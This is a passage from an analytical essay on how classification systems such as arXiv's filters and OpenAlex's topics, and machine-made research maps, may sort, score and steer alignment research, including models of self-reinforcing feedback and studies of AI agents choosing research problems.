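The evidence that the category itself harmed anyone is fairly weak. Sisyphus's career had gone badly long before the dispute, and a human referee, not the classifier, gave the reason for the rejection. Reyes-Galindo did not measure how many readers a paper lost when arXiv moved it to general physics. None of the moderators or journal editors could imagine a journal rejecting a paper because of the move, though some younger researchers feared it. Even the filtered authors agreed that arXiv worked well most of the time.

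It is also unclear how much the software influenced moderators. They disliked the suggestion that it shaped their decisions, and Reyes-Galindo did not test whether it did. But updates to the filters relied partly on moderators' decisions, so the program was learning from people who had already seen its scores.

The interviews took place in 2015, when Ginsparg's team was still constantly retraining the software, so the details may no longer apply. The interviews are still good evidence of how a sorting tool can turn into a test of quality. In alignment, the main risk is to papers that use new or borrowed vocabulary. A program of this kind could classify a paper as an outlier because it discusses language models in terms from moral philosophy, or in terms that only one forum uses.

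### From Wikipedia concepts to citation clusters

OpenAlex doesn't decide whether anyone may publish. It classifies works that already exist, and other organizations use its categories to search and count them.

OpenAlex at first classified works by "concepts", a vocabulary based on Wikipedia and taken from an earlier Microsoft index. Concepts ranged from "medicine" to "analysis of molecular variance". OpenAlex trained a program on the tags that Microsoft had given to past papers, so its classification began as an imitation of Microsoft's. OpenAlex's *Topics* explains that a work received every concept that scored above a threshold, along with the broader concepts above those. Searches by concept found most of the relevant works, but also many irrelevant ones.

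This seems to have happened to one of the best-known alignment papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One website lists it with tags that appear to be old OpenAlex concepts. None of the tags refers to alignment. "Language model" and "Reinforcement learning" are sensible, but the others include "Set (abstract data type)" and "Simple (philosophy)", probably because the abstract contains the phrases "a set of" prompts and "simple mistakes".

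In early 2024 OpenAlex introduced topics to replace concepts. Nees Jan van Eck and Ludo Waltman of Leiden University had done the groundwork, which they describe in *An open approach for classifying research publications*. They used 1.7 billion citation links to group 71 million works from 2000 to 2023 into 4,521 small research areas, each with at least 1,000 publications. The grouping took about 70 hours on one computer.

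They then gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the titles of the 250 most cited works in each area and asked for a name, keywords and a short summary. Naming all the areas cost slightly under $50, or about a cent each. The prompt described the titles as "a representative sample", but Murray and colleagues found in their experiments with labels that the most cited papers in a cluster are often atypical. Van Eck and Waltman thought the names were much better than the lists of terms they had used before, but did not test this systematically.

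Their method also produced 917 middle-sized areas and 20 large ones, but the language model's names for these were unsatisfactory. OpenAlex instead put its topics (now 4,516) under broad headings taken from the journal classification used by Scopus, a commercial database. These headings consist of 252 subfields, 26 fields and four domains. Each topic belongs to only one subfield, even if its papers come from journals in several.

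The classification therefore combines citation clusters, names from a language model and headings designed for journals. Pasin (2024), in *Unpacking OpenAlex topics classification*, found the hierarchy sensible and many of the names impressively specific, but the placement of individual papers less reliable. In a few spot checks of familiar papers, Pasin found a publication on medieval Scotland under a topic about Wales, and a paper on databases and interface design under language processing. These checks were too few and too selective to give an error rate, but OpenAlex later reported much the same problem.

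### A new classifier for the same topics

In October 2026 OpenAlex replaced the classifier that assigns works to topics. The topics kept their names, descriptions and places in the hierarchy.

| | Concepts | Topics before October 2026 | Topics since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the categories | Wikipedia, through a Microsoft index | Citation clusters | The same clusters |
| What the classifier learned from | Microsoft's tags | The cluster each work belonged to | Topics that a language model chose for 2 million works |
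| What a work can receive | Every concept above a threshold | Up to three topics | Up to three topics |

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, chose the 2 million training labels. OpenAlex used them to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which can sort the whole index. Qwen3-8B classifies each paper from its title, its abstract and the name of its journal or repository. Unlike the old classifier, it doesn't use citations, so it can classify a new paper as well as an old one.

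OpenAlex tested both classifiers on a random set of works. Two AI judges from different companies assigned each work a topic based on its title and abstract, without access to the classifiers' results. OpenAlex also compared the classifiers' results for arXiv papers with the categories the papers' authors had selected.

| Test | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic as the AI judges | 24.8% | 81.7% |
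| Same field as the AI judges | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Same field as the arXiv author's category | 75% | 83% |

The old classifier scores very poorly in the first two rows, which test it on a task it was not trained to do. Suppose the imaginary paper about a probe for deceptive models mostly cites interpretability research, while its title and abstract mostly discuss deception. The old classifier was trained to predict a paper's citation cluster, so putting this one with interpretability would have been correct by that standard. Judges who saw only the title and abstract might have chosen a topic about deception, if there were one, and the test would have counted the old classifier's answer as wrong. The new classifier was trained on labels that another language model chose to fit each work's subject, which is nearly the same task as the judges'. OpenAlex acknowledges that the test measures fit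 to the text and favours the new system.

The judges may also have agreed with Claude Opus 5.5 for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could interpret a topic's name in similar ways.

The comparison with arXiv is fairer because neither system was trained to match arXiv authors' choices. By that measure, the new classifier is better by eight percentage points and removes about a third of the mismatches, a real improvement but far smaller than the first two rows suggest. Almost every arXiv paper has an abstract, while OpenAlex says its largest gains came from works without one, works not in English, and records such as datasets. The arXiv test also compares only the 26 broad fields, so a classifier could pass by putting every alignment paper in computer science, even if it chose the wrong topic for all of them.

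The new classifier also gives a confidence score for each work. The score is at least 90% for 64% of works, and the classifier labels 94.5% of those correctly. If these works are similar to those in the first test, where it labeled 81.7% correctly, then it labels only about six in ten of the rest correctly. Papers that could reasonably fit two categories are probably common among the lower-scoring works.

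The switch kept the topic names but changed what a topic means. A topic used to be a group of works that cited one another, and its name was a summary that GPT-3.5 added afterwards. Now a work belongs to a topic if its text matches the subject, and a classifier can identify that subject only from the name, the description or examples chosen to fit them. GPT-3.5's summaries have therefore become close to definitions. Most people who search by topic will prefer this, because they expect papers under "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" to be about that subject. But people who study research communities have lost some of what the old topics recorded about which works cite one another.

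### Keeping the old version

OpenAlex made its old results unusually easy to recover after the change. It published every work's old topics and scores as of 5 October 2026, and files showing where the works in each old topic went. People can run new text through the old classifier on OpenAlex's website until 13 January 2027. After that, they can still run it themselves because OpenAlex (2024) released the trained model and its training data.

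Rogue Scholar (2026), an archive of science blogs, organizes its collection by OpenAlex's 252 subfields. It chose this classification partly because it could run the classifier on its own computers. It also considered the German Research Foundation's subject areas, but those were designed for grant review panels. An organization with its own copy of a classifier can decide when to update it, but its results will stop matching OpenAlex's if it waits.

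The old files matter because a count by topic can change even when the research hasn't. In *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* (Augustyn, 2026), a user reported that about 27% of documents had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Another user replied that the gap began in October 2025 and peaked in November, when perhaps over 80% were missing. A chart of alignment papers by topic would have shown a sharp drop that autumn. OpenAlex later announced in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works. About 10% of works still have no topic, mostly because their records contain too little text.

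OpenAlex replaced the classifier but kept the same 4,516 topics. Other databases and websites refer to the topics by number, so a new list would have broken those links. Whatever OpenAlex's reasons were, users could adapt more easily to a work changing topics than to a topic disappearing.

### How a subfield changes a citation score

Moving a work to another topic can also change how successful it appears. Research evaluators rarely compare raw citation counts, because a typical paper in medicine collects more citations than one in history. They often use field-weighted citation impact, or FWCI. OpenAlex's *Citations* gives the formula:

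FWCI = citations received / average citations of similar works

OpenAlex scores a work by comparing its citations with the average for works of the same type, from the same year and in the same subfield. It counts citations from the year of publication and the next three years. A score of 1.0 is average, and 2.0 means twice the average. About 218 million works had a score in mid-2026.

Suppose an alignment paper from 2023 has received 12 citations by the end of 2026. If OpenAlex puts it in a subfield where similar papers average 6 citations, it scores 12 / 6 = 2.0. In a subfield where the average is 15, it scores 12 / 15 = 0.8. The choice of subfield therefore determines whether the paper is rated above or below average. This could easily affect theoretical work on agents, because it might go under either philosophy or artificial intelligence, and philosophy papers usually receive fewer citations.

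A work's score can change even if the work stays in the same subfield. Suppose a subfield has four articles with 12, 6, 4 and 2 citations. The average is 6, so the first article scores 2.0. If a new classifier moves the two least cited articles elsewhere and brings in one with 27 citations, the average rises to 15 and the first article's score drops to 0.8.

Scores therefore changed for most works at once in October 2026, even if their citation counts did not. The new classifier moved many works into different subfields, which changed the averages in both the subfields they left and the ones they joined.

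The *Financial Times* used OpenAlex's FWCI in its Research Insights ranking, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. A university could rise or fall in such a ranking because its papers, or other people's, had moved to different categories. The effect is probably small for a large university, because increases and decreases will partly cancel out. They are less likely to cancel out for a small research group with 20 papers in one specialty.

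Databases already give very different scores. In the discussion *Adoption of OpenAlex FwCI*, a user compared a set of papers in OpenAlex and in SciVal, a commercial tool that uses Scopus data. OpenAlex's scores were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high. The number of citations per paper was similar, so the user concluded that the fields caused the gap. That may be right, but another possible cause is that OpenAlex covers many works that nobody has cited, which lower the average that other papers are compared with. A university would therefore learn very little by comparing its OpenAlex score with a rival's SciVal score.

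### Where alignment papers go

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published account of which topics OpenAlex assigns to the best-known alignment papers, or of whether it has a topic for alignment. The closest statement comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which had to write its own definition of AI safety research for its charts, partly because leading research repositories had no single category for the field. ETO was not writing specifically about OpenAlex.

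Alignment may not have its own OpenAlex topic, given how the topics were made. Van Eck and Waltman used data from November 2023 and required at least 1,000 publications for each area. Research on adversarial attacks was easily large enough by then, judging by Toner and Acharya's largest cluster, but smaller parts of alignment were not. Silva and Oduro counted 37 papers on agent foundations and even fewer on scheming and deception. Even if OpenAlex had contained ten times as many papers on agent foundations, they would have been too few to form a topic. Later growth in these subjects can't produce one either, because the new classifier can only choose from the existing 4,516 topics.

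OpenAlex does have a topic for a neighbouring subject, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A copy of its entry lists 14,858 works, and the description mentions "understanding deep neural networks", black-box models and techniques that show which parts of an image influenced a program's answer. The imaginary paper about a probe could plausibly go there. Readers would then find it among studies of medical images and loan decisions, and the part about models deceiving their evaluators would have no heading.

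Some policymakers will also see alignment research sorted by these topics. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that tracks AI policy, lists the OpenAlex topics relevant to each policy area on its AI website, including health, education and finance. An AI paper counts under an area only if it has at least one of that area's topics. A paper on hospital chatbots that flatter their users could be missing from the health figures if all its topics concerned language models.

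OpenAlex publishes the topics it assigns to each work and lets anyone run its classifier on any abstract. Until 13 January 2027, people can also compare the topics assigned by the old and new classifiers. A useful check would record the topics of perhaps 50 well-known alignment papers under both systems, along with the date. If the papers were spread over a dozen topics, a search for any one topic would miss most of the field.

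So far, people who map AI safety, such as Silva and Oduro, have used OpenAlex mainly as a source of papers and supplied their own categories. This lets them work around an unsuitable OpenAlex topic, but a researcher whose employer looks at citation scores has to accept whichever subfield OpenAlex assigns.

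## How a machine-made map could reinforce itself

Anyone updating a research map uses papers whose authors may have consulted the previous version. Suppose a map gives interpretability a large heading and deception a small one. A student looking for a topic assumes the important work is under the large heading and writes a paper on interpretability, which makes that heading even larger at the next update. The student's paper also becomes part of the text that companies train language models on, and one of those models may propose the headings for a later map.

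This loop has four links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and funders rely on a map | US officials used ChatGPT's labels when cancelling humanities grants | That anyone has funded or dropped alignment work because of a map |
| They produce papers in its terms | AI agents work on the problems that people assign them from a list | That human alignment researchers change their topics and not just their wording |
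| Those papers shape the next map | This is true of any map made from papers | How much of a category's growth comes from the earlier map |
| Those papers shape the models that draw maps | Models name clusters with headings they learned from existing text | That any particular map has changed the headings models propose |

Nobody seems to have observed the whole loop for any map of research. Even if every link exists, the combined effect could be small. If one in five researchers consults a map, and one in ten of those changes topic because of it, the map changes the subject of 2% of papers. That matters more if the effect builds up over time than if it fades.

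### Why early accidents can last

A choice has increasing returns if each person who makes it increases its appeal to the next person. The simplest model is an urn that starts with one paper in category A and one in category B. Each new paper joins a category with a probability equal to that category's current share. The first new paper is equally likely to join either. If it joins A, then A has two of the three papers, and the next paper joins A with probability 2/3.

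After many papers, each category's share settles at a level that doesn't depend on anything about the two subjects. Chance affects that level most while the field is small. If each category starts with one paper, every final share is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one category ends up with more than 80% of the papers. If each starts with 50, A's final share will be between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

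Now suppose that a fraction *e* of papers ignore the map and split evenly between the categories. If A's present share is *s*, the next paper joins A with probability

(1 − *e*)*s* + *e*/2

Call the distance from an even split *d*, so that *d* = *s* − 1/2. The paper that brings the total to *n* multiplies the expected distance by 1 − *e*/*n*. Over many papers these small reductions combine, and between *m* papers and *n* papers the result is approximately

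*d*ₙ ≈ *d*ₘ × (*n*/*m*)^(−*e*)

An 80:20 split at 100 papers has a distance of 0.30 from an even split. With *e* = 0.1, the expected distance at 10,000 papers is 0.30 × 100^(−0.1), or about 0.19, which is a split of 69:31.

| Papers that ignore the map | Expected split at 10,000 papers |
|---|---|
| None | 80:20 |
| 10% | 69:31 |
| 30% | 58:42 |
| 50% | 53:47 |

If *e* is above zero, the imbalance eventually disappears, but this can take a very long time. With *e* = 0.1, a field has to grow to 2¹⁰ times as many papers to halve the imbalance, so a field with 100 papers would need more than 100,000.

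The model makes some strong assumptions. There are only ever two categories, and papers never move between them. Both subjects are assumed to deserve equal attention, but if A really deserves 80% of the work, an 80:20 split is no distortion. The model also assumes that each category attracts new papers in exact proportion to its size. If large categories attracted more than their share, one category would end up with nearly all the papers. If they attracted less, the imbalance would fade much faster.

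Supervisors, conferences and friends also lead researchers to follow the crowd, so the map's own effect is only the change it makes to *e*. If 30% of papers would ignore the crowd without a map and 10% would with one, the map is responsible for the difference between a 58:42 split and a 69:31 split. Nobody has measured *e* for alignment research.

The recent history of AI safety doesn't fit the urn model well. Interpretability had the largest share of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied in 2020, but research on robustness, attacks and related subjects had overtaken it by 2025. The arrival of chat models apparently influenced this shift more than the size of the existing categories did. In a field that changes this quickly, early accidents may not have time to become entrenched.

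### A loop between people and chatbots

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a related feedback loop, in which people tell a chatbot what they think, its developers train it on what people say, and it repeats their opinions back to them. A user who takes the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, which would lead to the right answer if nobody talked to anyone else. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight *λ*₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. Everyone converges on the truth if

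(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, they become confident in a false value. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 each are enough to reach the threshold. Old evidence then multiplies faster than new measurements arrive, so the earliest errors determine the result, much as the earliest papers do in the urn.

A map could mislead researchers in the same way if they took the size of a heading as independent evidence that its subject was important, even though their own papers had helped make the heading large. But the model applies only if they never notice this. People who know that a heading's size reflects the number of papers can allow for it, and Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking as one of the forces that counteract lock-in.

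They also ran simulations in which 100 agents, all run on a small OpenAI model, held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics tested, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, since the experimenters had told the agents how much to trust the authority.

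The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages and looked for a change in the trend whenever the site switched to a new version of a model. For concepts related to morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downwards after all three switches. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two.

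Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right because a new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without feeding anyone's opinions back to them. The researchers also suggest that science could develop a similar echo chamber if both authors and reviewers use language models, but they say this still needs strong evidence.

### Narrower research without a map

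*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI and the range of scientific topics. The researchers used a language model to find papers that apply AI methods among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They then turned papers into embeddings and measured how wide a region was covered by samples of AI papers and samples of other papers. The median width was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, which covered a narrower region in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

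The comparison by Hao and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so those papers could cluster tightly without narrowing what everyone else studied. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect. Scientists who use AI may simply prefer certain subjects.

The study's most useful result for alignment is that research that uses AI clustered on topics with available data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to how much of this research it attracted. Scientists also had a reason to choose topics where AI tools worked, since those who used the tools published three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations. So a field can narrow without a map, because some problems are easier to work on.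 The study leaves out computer science and mostly covers methods older than large language models, so it doesn't measure this effect in alignment. In alignment, the nearest equivalent to abundant data is probably a benchmark.

### How alike are different models?

If researchers ask several language models to draw maps, the models' errors should partly cancel out, but less so if the models make the same errors.

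In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Using embeddings, they found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same prompt. Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

That comparison overstates the similarity, because two answers about time will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But the original study had no human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer's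 team could make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were considerably more alike than people's, even after accounting for the structure of the answers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared 219,655 research ideas from AI systems with human papers in the same 155 research areas. The average distance between two AI ideas was 7.5% smaller than between two human papers, and switching to a different model barely increased it.

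The AI ideas also stayed closer to the systems' starting papers, at an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for later human papers. But the gap depended heavily on the instructions and software around the model. A single request for a novel idea gave an average distance of 0.27, while a group of agents told to propose something "unlike anything seen before" reached 0.38.

None of these studies asked models to build taxonomies. In *TaxoBench*, one recent model divided the same papers into much finer categories than another did, but the two taxonomies could still have shared most of their main headings.

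### Which papers the models favour

A newcomer may skip the map and ask a chatbot what to read. Models tend to suggest papers that are already famous. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references supplied by ten models and found that the genuine ones had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields concerned. Part of that gap may come from counting only genuine references, because a model is more likely to get the details of an obscure paper wrong and so produce a reference that doesn't exist. But *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models' choices were still 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those of human authors citing for the same purpose. An earlier experiment by Algaba and others, summarized in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), found the same preference along with one for more recent papers, which should at least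 help new subjects.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether the preference remains when a model can't see which papers are famous. They took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, changed the dates and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

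The 12 most cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 16% if the models had chosen at random. The models had similar preferences, with an average correlation of 0.65, and favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied work. Even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of an average model's excess concentration.

Eight human experts did 53 of the same 120 tasks and showed no shared favourites. That contrast with the models is less solid than the models' own results, because one expert did 41 of the 53. The experts' choices could also look random because they weren't choosing very carefully.

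Alemohammad and colleagues also built part of the loop. In each of 12 rounds, eight of the models wrote papers, which joined the collection the models chose from in the next round. Citations stayed more concentrated than chance would produce, but the excess didn't build up. It was 9 to 15 percentage points in the first round and 2 to 11 in the last. However, the models always chose from a random selection of papers, so being cited didn't make a paper easier to find. A map that gave popular subjects more space would make papers on those subjects easier to find, and the experiment didn't test the effect of that.

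### When AI agents work from a list of alignment problems

In 2026 several groups had AI agents do alignment research. This makes the second link of the loop much more direct, because an agent generally works on the problem in its instructions, while a human researcher can look at a map and forget it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and compared scores. Human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. On those seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

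Chen and colleagues chose failures that were widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show. These criteria are sensible, but choosing widely studied failures directs new work to subjects that already have a lot of it, as with the urn. Each failure also needed public benchmarks. Without them, the paper says, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model fees, compared with $150 for an hour of a human researcher's time. If agents make research on listed problems this cheap, unlisted problems could fall behind even if nobody thinks they are less important.

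The list also fixes what each problem means. For these agents, deception meant a model under pressure stating something it knows to be false, which excludes misleading people by omission. The imaginary paper about a probe for deceptive models would fit that definition only if its model told lies.

Agents working on the same problem often chose the same kind of solution. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used a technique called preference optimization. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. Before starting, the agents also received other agents' survey of earlier methods, which is a small machine-made map. The survey helped in one sycophancy test, where removing it reduced the improvement from 29% to 21% of the maximum possible. But that test was a single run, and it doesn't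 show whether the survey caused the convergence.

The convergence was also flexible, since agents changed their approach on two other failures when something else worked better. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the agents found more unusual ones that did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

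Telling agents where to start can also keep them apart. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and measured variety by Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, while six in one family, two in another and one in a third give 1.22. Without assigned directions, the agents soon gathered in a few families, such as self-training. In the version that worked better, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), a person gave each agent a different direction that was "very ambiguous and short". Those agents stayed more varied and got better results faster.

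This measure of variety also depends on a taxonomy. Claude sorted the ideas into the 11 families, one of which was "other", so two agents with quite different ideas about self-training would have counted as doing the same thing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how a map affects the choice of problem. Agents read papers published up to 2025 and wrote research proposals in four areas of AI, none of them alignment. Some received only a definition of the area, while others also received a map listing its most common tasks and methods, with each one's share of recent papers. In another version, each agent had an assigned topic and could read proposals from earlier rounds. The table shows the diversity of ideas for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on a scale from 0 to 100.

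| What the agents received | Machine-learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 17 | 15 | 19 | 13 |
| Definition and map | 15 | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| Assigned topics and earlier proposals | 53 | 52 | 53 | 63 |
| Human papers from 2026, for comparison | 85 | 87 | 84 | 88 |

The agents did not spread out when the map showed them how crowded each subject was. Diversity fell slightly in three areas and rose slightly in one. With the map, the output of an older model, Llama 4 Scout, also became less varied in three areas and stayed the same in the fourth. Assigning topics affected diversity far more.

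But Zhong and colleagues assigned topics roughly in proportion to how many papers each already had, with extra weight for recent years, which is nearly the same rule as the urn's. Agents given topics this way can produce varied proposals and still preserve each topic's existing share of the field, so a laboratory that checks only for variety could miss the feedback loop.

People still decide which problems go on the list and how to measure progress on them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects this conceptual work to be harder to automate than experiments because it has no clear signal of success. If experiments become plentiful first, a mistake in the list will misdirect much more research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that alignment researchers have to rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests, and that a large body of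 AI-written research could contain related errors that are hard to spot. A problem with 500 such papers listed under it might look well understood even if they all share one mistake.

### The case that cheap maps prevent entrenchment

Someone who dislikes a machine-made map of alignment can produce a usable rival over a weekend, which a psychiatrist who disliked the DSM in 1985 could not do. Grouping the works behind OpenAlex's topics took one computer about three days, and alignment has only a tiny fraction as many papers. A reader can easily ask for a map organized around a particular question, then ask for another with different headings an hour later. If everyone does this, no category lasts long enough to become entrenched, and the urn model no longer applies because papers don't stay where someone first put them.

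Maps can also coexist. The four maps of AI safety compared earlier had no heading in common, and a researcher who consulted all of them would see that there is no single correct way to divide the field. Most researchers probably consult none of them and learn what to work on from colleagues, so the maps can't influence many papers.

A machine-made map may even widen a field. People who draw maps by hand tend to add the most detail on subjects they know well, but a program can read every abstract, including those by people its developer has never heard of. In the astrophysics experiment, two maps that combined several kinds of information included many papers that the citation maps had left out.

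Some readers also use a map to find where others aren't working. Suppose that a fraction *c* of papers in the urn come from such readers, who join A with a probability equal to B's share. The exponent in the formula then changes from −*e* to −(*e* + 2*c*), so a paper from someone avoiding the crowd affects it twice as much as a paper from someone ignoring the map. If 10% of papers come from people who ignore the map and another 10% from people who avoid the crowd, the 80:20 split falls to 58:42 by 10,000 papers. Without the second group, it falls to 69:31.

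AI tools don't necessarily narrow research, either. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more highly cited, though this depends on how researchers use the AI. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system that keeps track of research ideas and divides its experiments among them, and report that this lets people control how broadly it searches. Narrowing may also do less harm than it seems to. Experts who reviewed the proposals in Zhong and colleagues' study without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. Experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas, but these ratings suggest that the agents weren't finding many good problems that people had missed.

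This is a strong argument against the idea that a map will become entrenched merely because software drew it. The argument is weaker when other people build on the map, because redrawing it is much easier than getting everyone to switch. OpenAlex, for instance, kept its old topics when it replaced its classifier. A new map also can't include research that nobody did. If an early heading led students into interpretability for ten years, every later map would show a lot of interpretability research, whatever headings it used.

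### What decides between the two cases

A map's influence depends more on how many separate decisions rely on it than on how many other maps exist. A thousand students who each glance at a different map will hardly change the field, but a laboratory that runs a thousand agents on one list of problems could, as could two or three large funders who agreed on the same headings. Alignment research is probably closer to the students' situation for now, but cheap agents could change that quickly.

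A map's effect also depends on whether people use it to find crowded areas of research or to avoid them. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study did not avoid crowded areas on their own, so someone who wants agents to work on neglected problems has to assign those problems deliberately, rather than dividing the work in proportion to past papers. That is possible only if the list includes problems without benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast failures that nobody has yet measured, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. Either would make it easier to add new problems to the list.

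A new map can correct an old one only if it draws on something the old one didn't affect, such as papers from outside the usual conferences or problems that people report without consulting a map. Having a second language model sort the same papers is a weaker check, because the second model has probably learned many of the same headings.

Researchers could test the first half of the loop with maps that already exist. One clustering study gave a heading to any topic with at least 50 papers, so a topic with 52 papers got one and a topic with 48 did not, though they hardly differed. Rerunning the program with a lower minimum would identify the topics that just missed. If headings attract research, topics just above the minimum should grow faster than topics just below it after people start using the map, but not before.

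## Designing a map so that it can be redrawn

People who make a map of research can decide how easy it will be to regroup the papers later and whether readers can tell which headings would remain if the method changed, though they can't control who relies on the map.

There are four main structures to choose from. Each would treat the imaginary paper about a probe for deceptive models differently.

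| Structure | Where the paper goes | What becomes easier | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Interpretability | Counting, since each paper appears once | Readers who look under deception miss the paper |
| Tree with several parents | A topic for lie-detection probes, under both interpretability and deception | Finding the paper from either heading | Totals overlap, and one bad link can misplace many papers |
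| Facets | Method: probe; threat: deception; system: language model | Regrouping papers by any facet | Every paper needs several labels |
| Parallel maps | With interpretability on a map of references, with deception on a map of vocabulary | Seeing where the maps disagree | Someone has to maintain the maps and choose between them |

### One parent or several

In a single tree, the headings' shares add up to 100%, and a reader who has finished with a heading knows that its papers don't appear anywhere else. But a heading's position in the tree suggests one meaning and hides others. *Examining the OpenAlex Concepts* (Zafar, 2025) discusses an example from the classification scholar Hope Olson. The Library of Congress's subject headings place "Women" under "Females", which suggests biology, but many of the headings under "Women", such as "Muslim women" and "Advertising and women", are about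 society and culture.

A single tree is also hard to redraw because it records only each paper's position. If the probe paper is filed under interpretability, the tree doesn't show that the paper is also about deception. Anyone who wants a map organized by threat has to go back to the papers.

Giving "Women" a second parent category, about society, would solve Olson's problem. Zafar's thesis examines OpenAlex's "concepts", a machine-made classification that let a category have more than one parent. The concepts, which OpenAlex used before its present topics, formed a hierarchy under 19 disciplines. Of about 65,000 concepts, only 29% belonged to a single discipline and 4,670 belonged to four or more, and some of them were in odd places.

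| Concept | Unexpected discipline | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Stover (the leaves and stalks of crops) | Mathematics | Through "field experiment", which is also a research method that uses statistics |
| Egg incubation | Art | Through "hatching", which is also a drawing technique |
| Wood-plastic composite | Mathematics | Through "composite number" |
| Security testing | Political science | Through "law" and then "cloud computing" |

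The hierarchy came from Microsoft's earlier index, whose developers used a formula for most of the links. Leaving out the weights it gave to individual papers, concept X became a child of concept Y if

(papers with both / papers with X) − (papers with both / papers with Y) > *ε*

where *ε* was usually between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose that 1,000 papers are about cloud computing, 10,000 are about law, and 300 are about both. The result is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. With *ε* at 0.2, cloud computing becomes a child of law, although 70% of its papers have nothing to do with law. Law was under political science, so everything under cloud computing ended up there too. Since papers inherited these broader concepts, a bad link in the hierarchy could become a wrong label on a paper.

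The same looseness had advantages. A reader could reach "literal translation" from linguistics, from sociology, which studies translators, or from computing, where programs do the translating. Zafar thinks such links could help people notice research moving between disciplines. But even this concept included translation in the geometric sense of moving a shape.

Most of these errors came from the way Microsoft made the links, not from allowing several parents. An American standard for controlled vocabularies also allows several parents, but it requires each link to mean "is a kind of", "is an example of" or "is part of". A skull can go under both "bone" and "head" because it is a kind of bone and part of the head, but stover has none of these relations to statistics.

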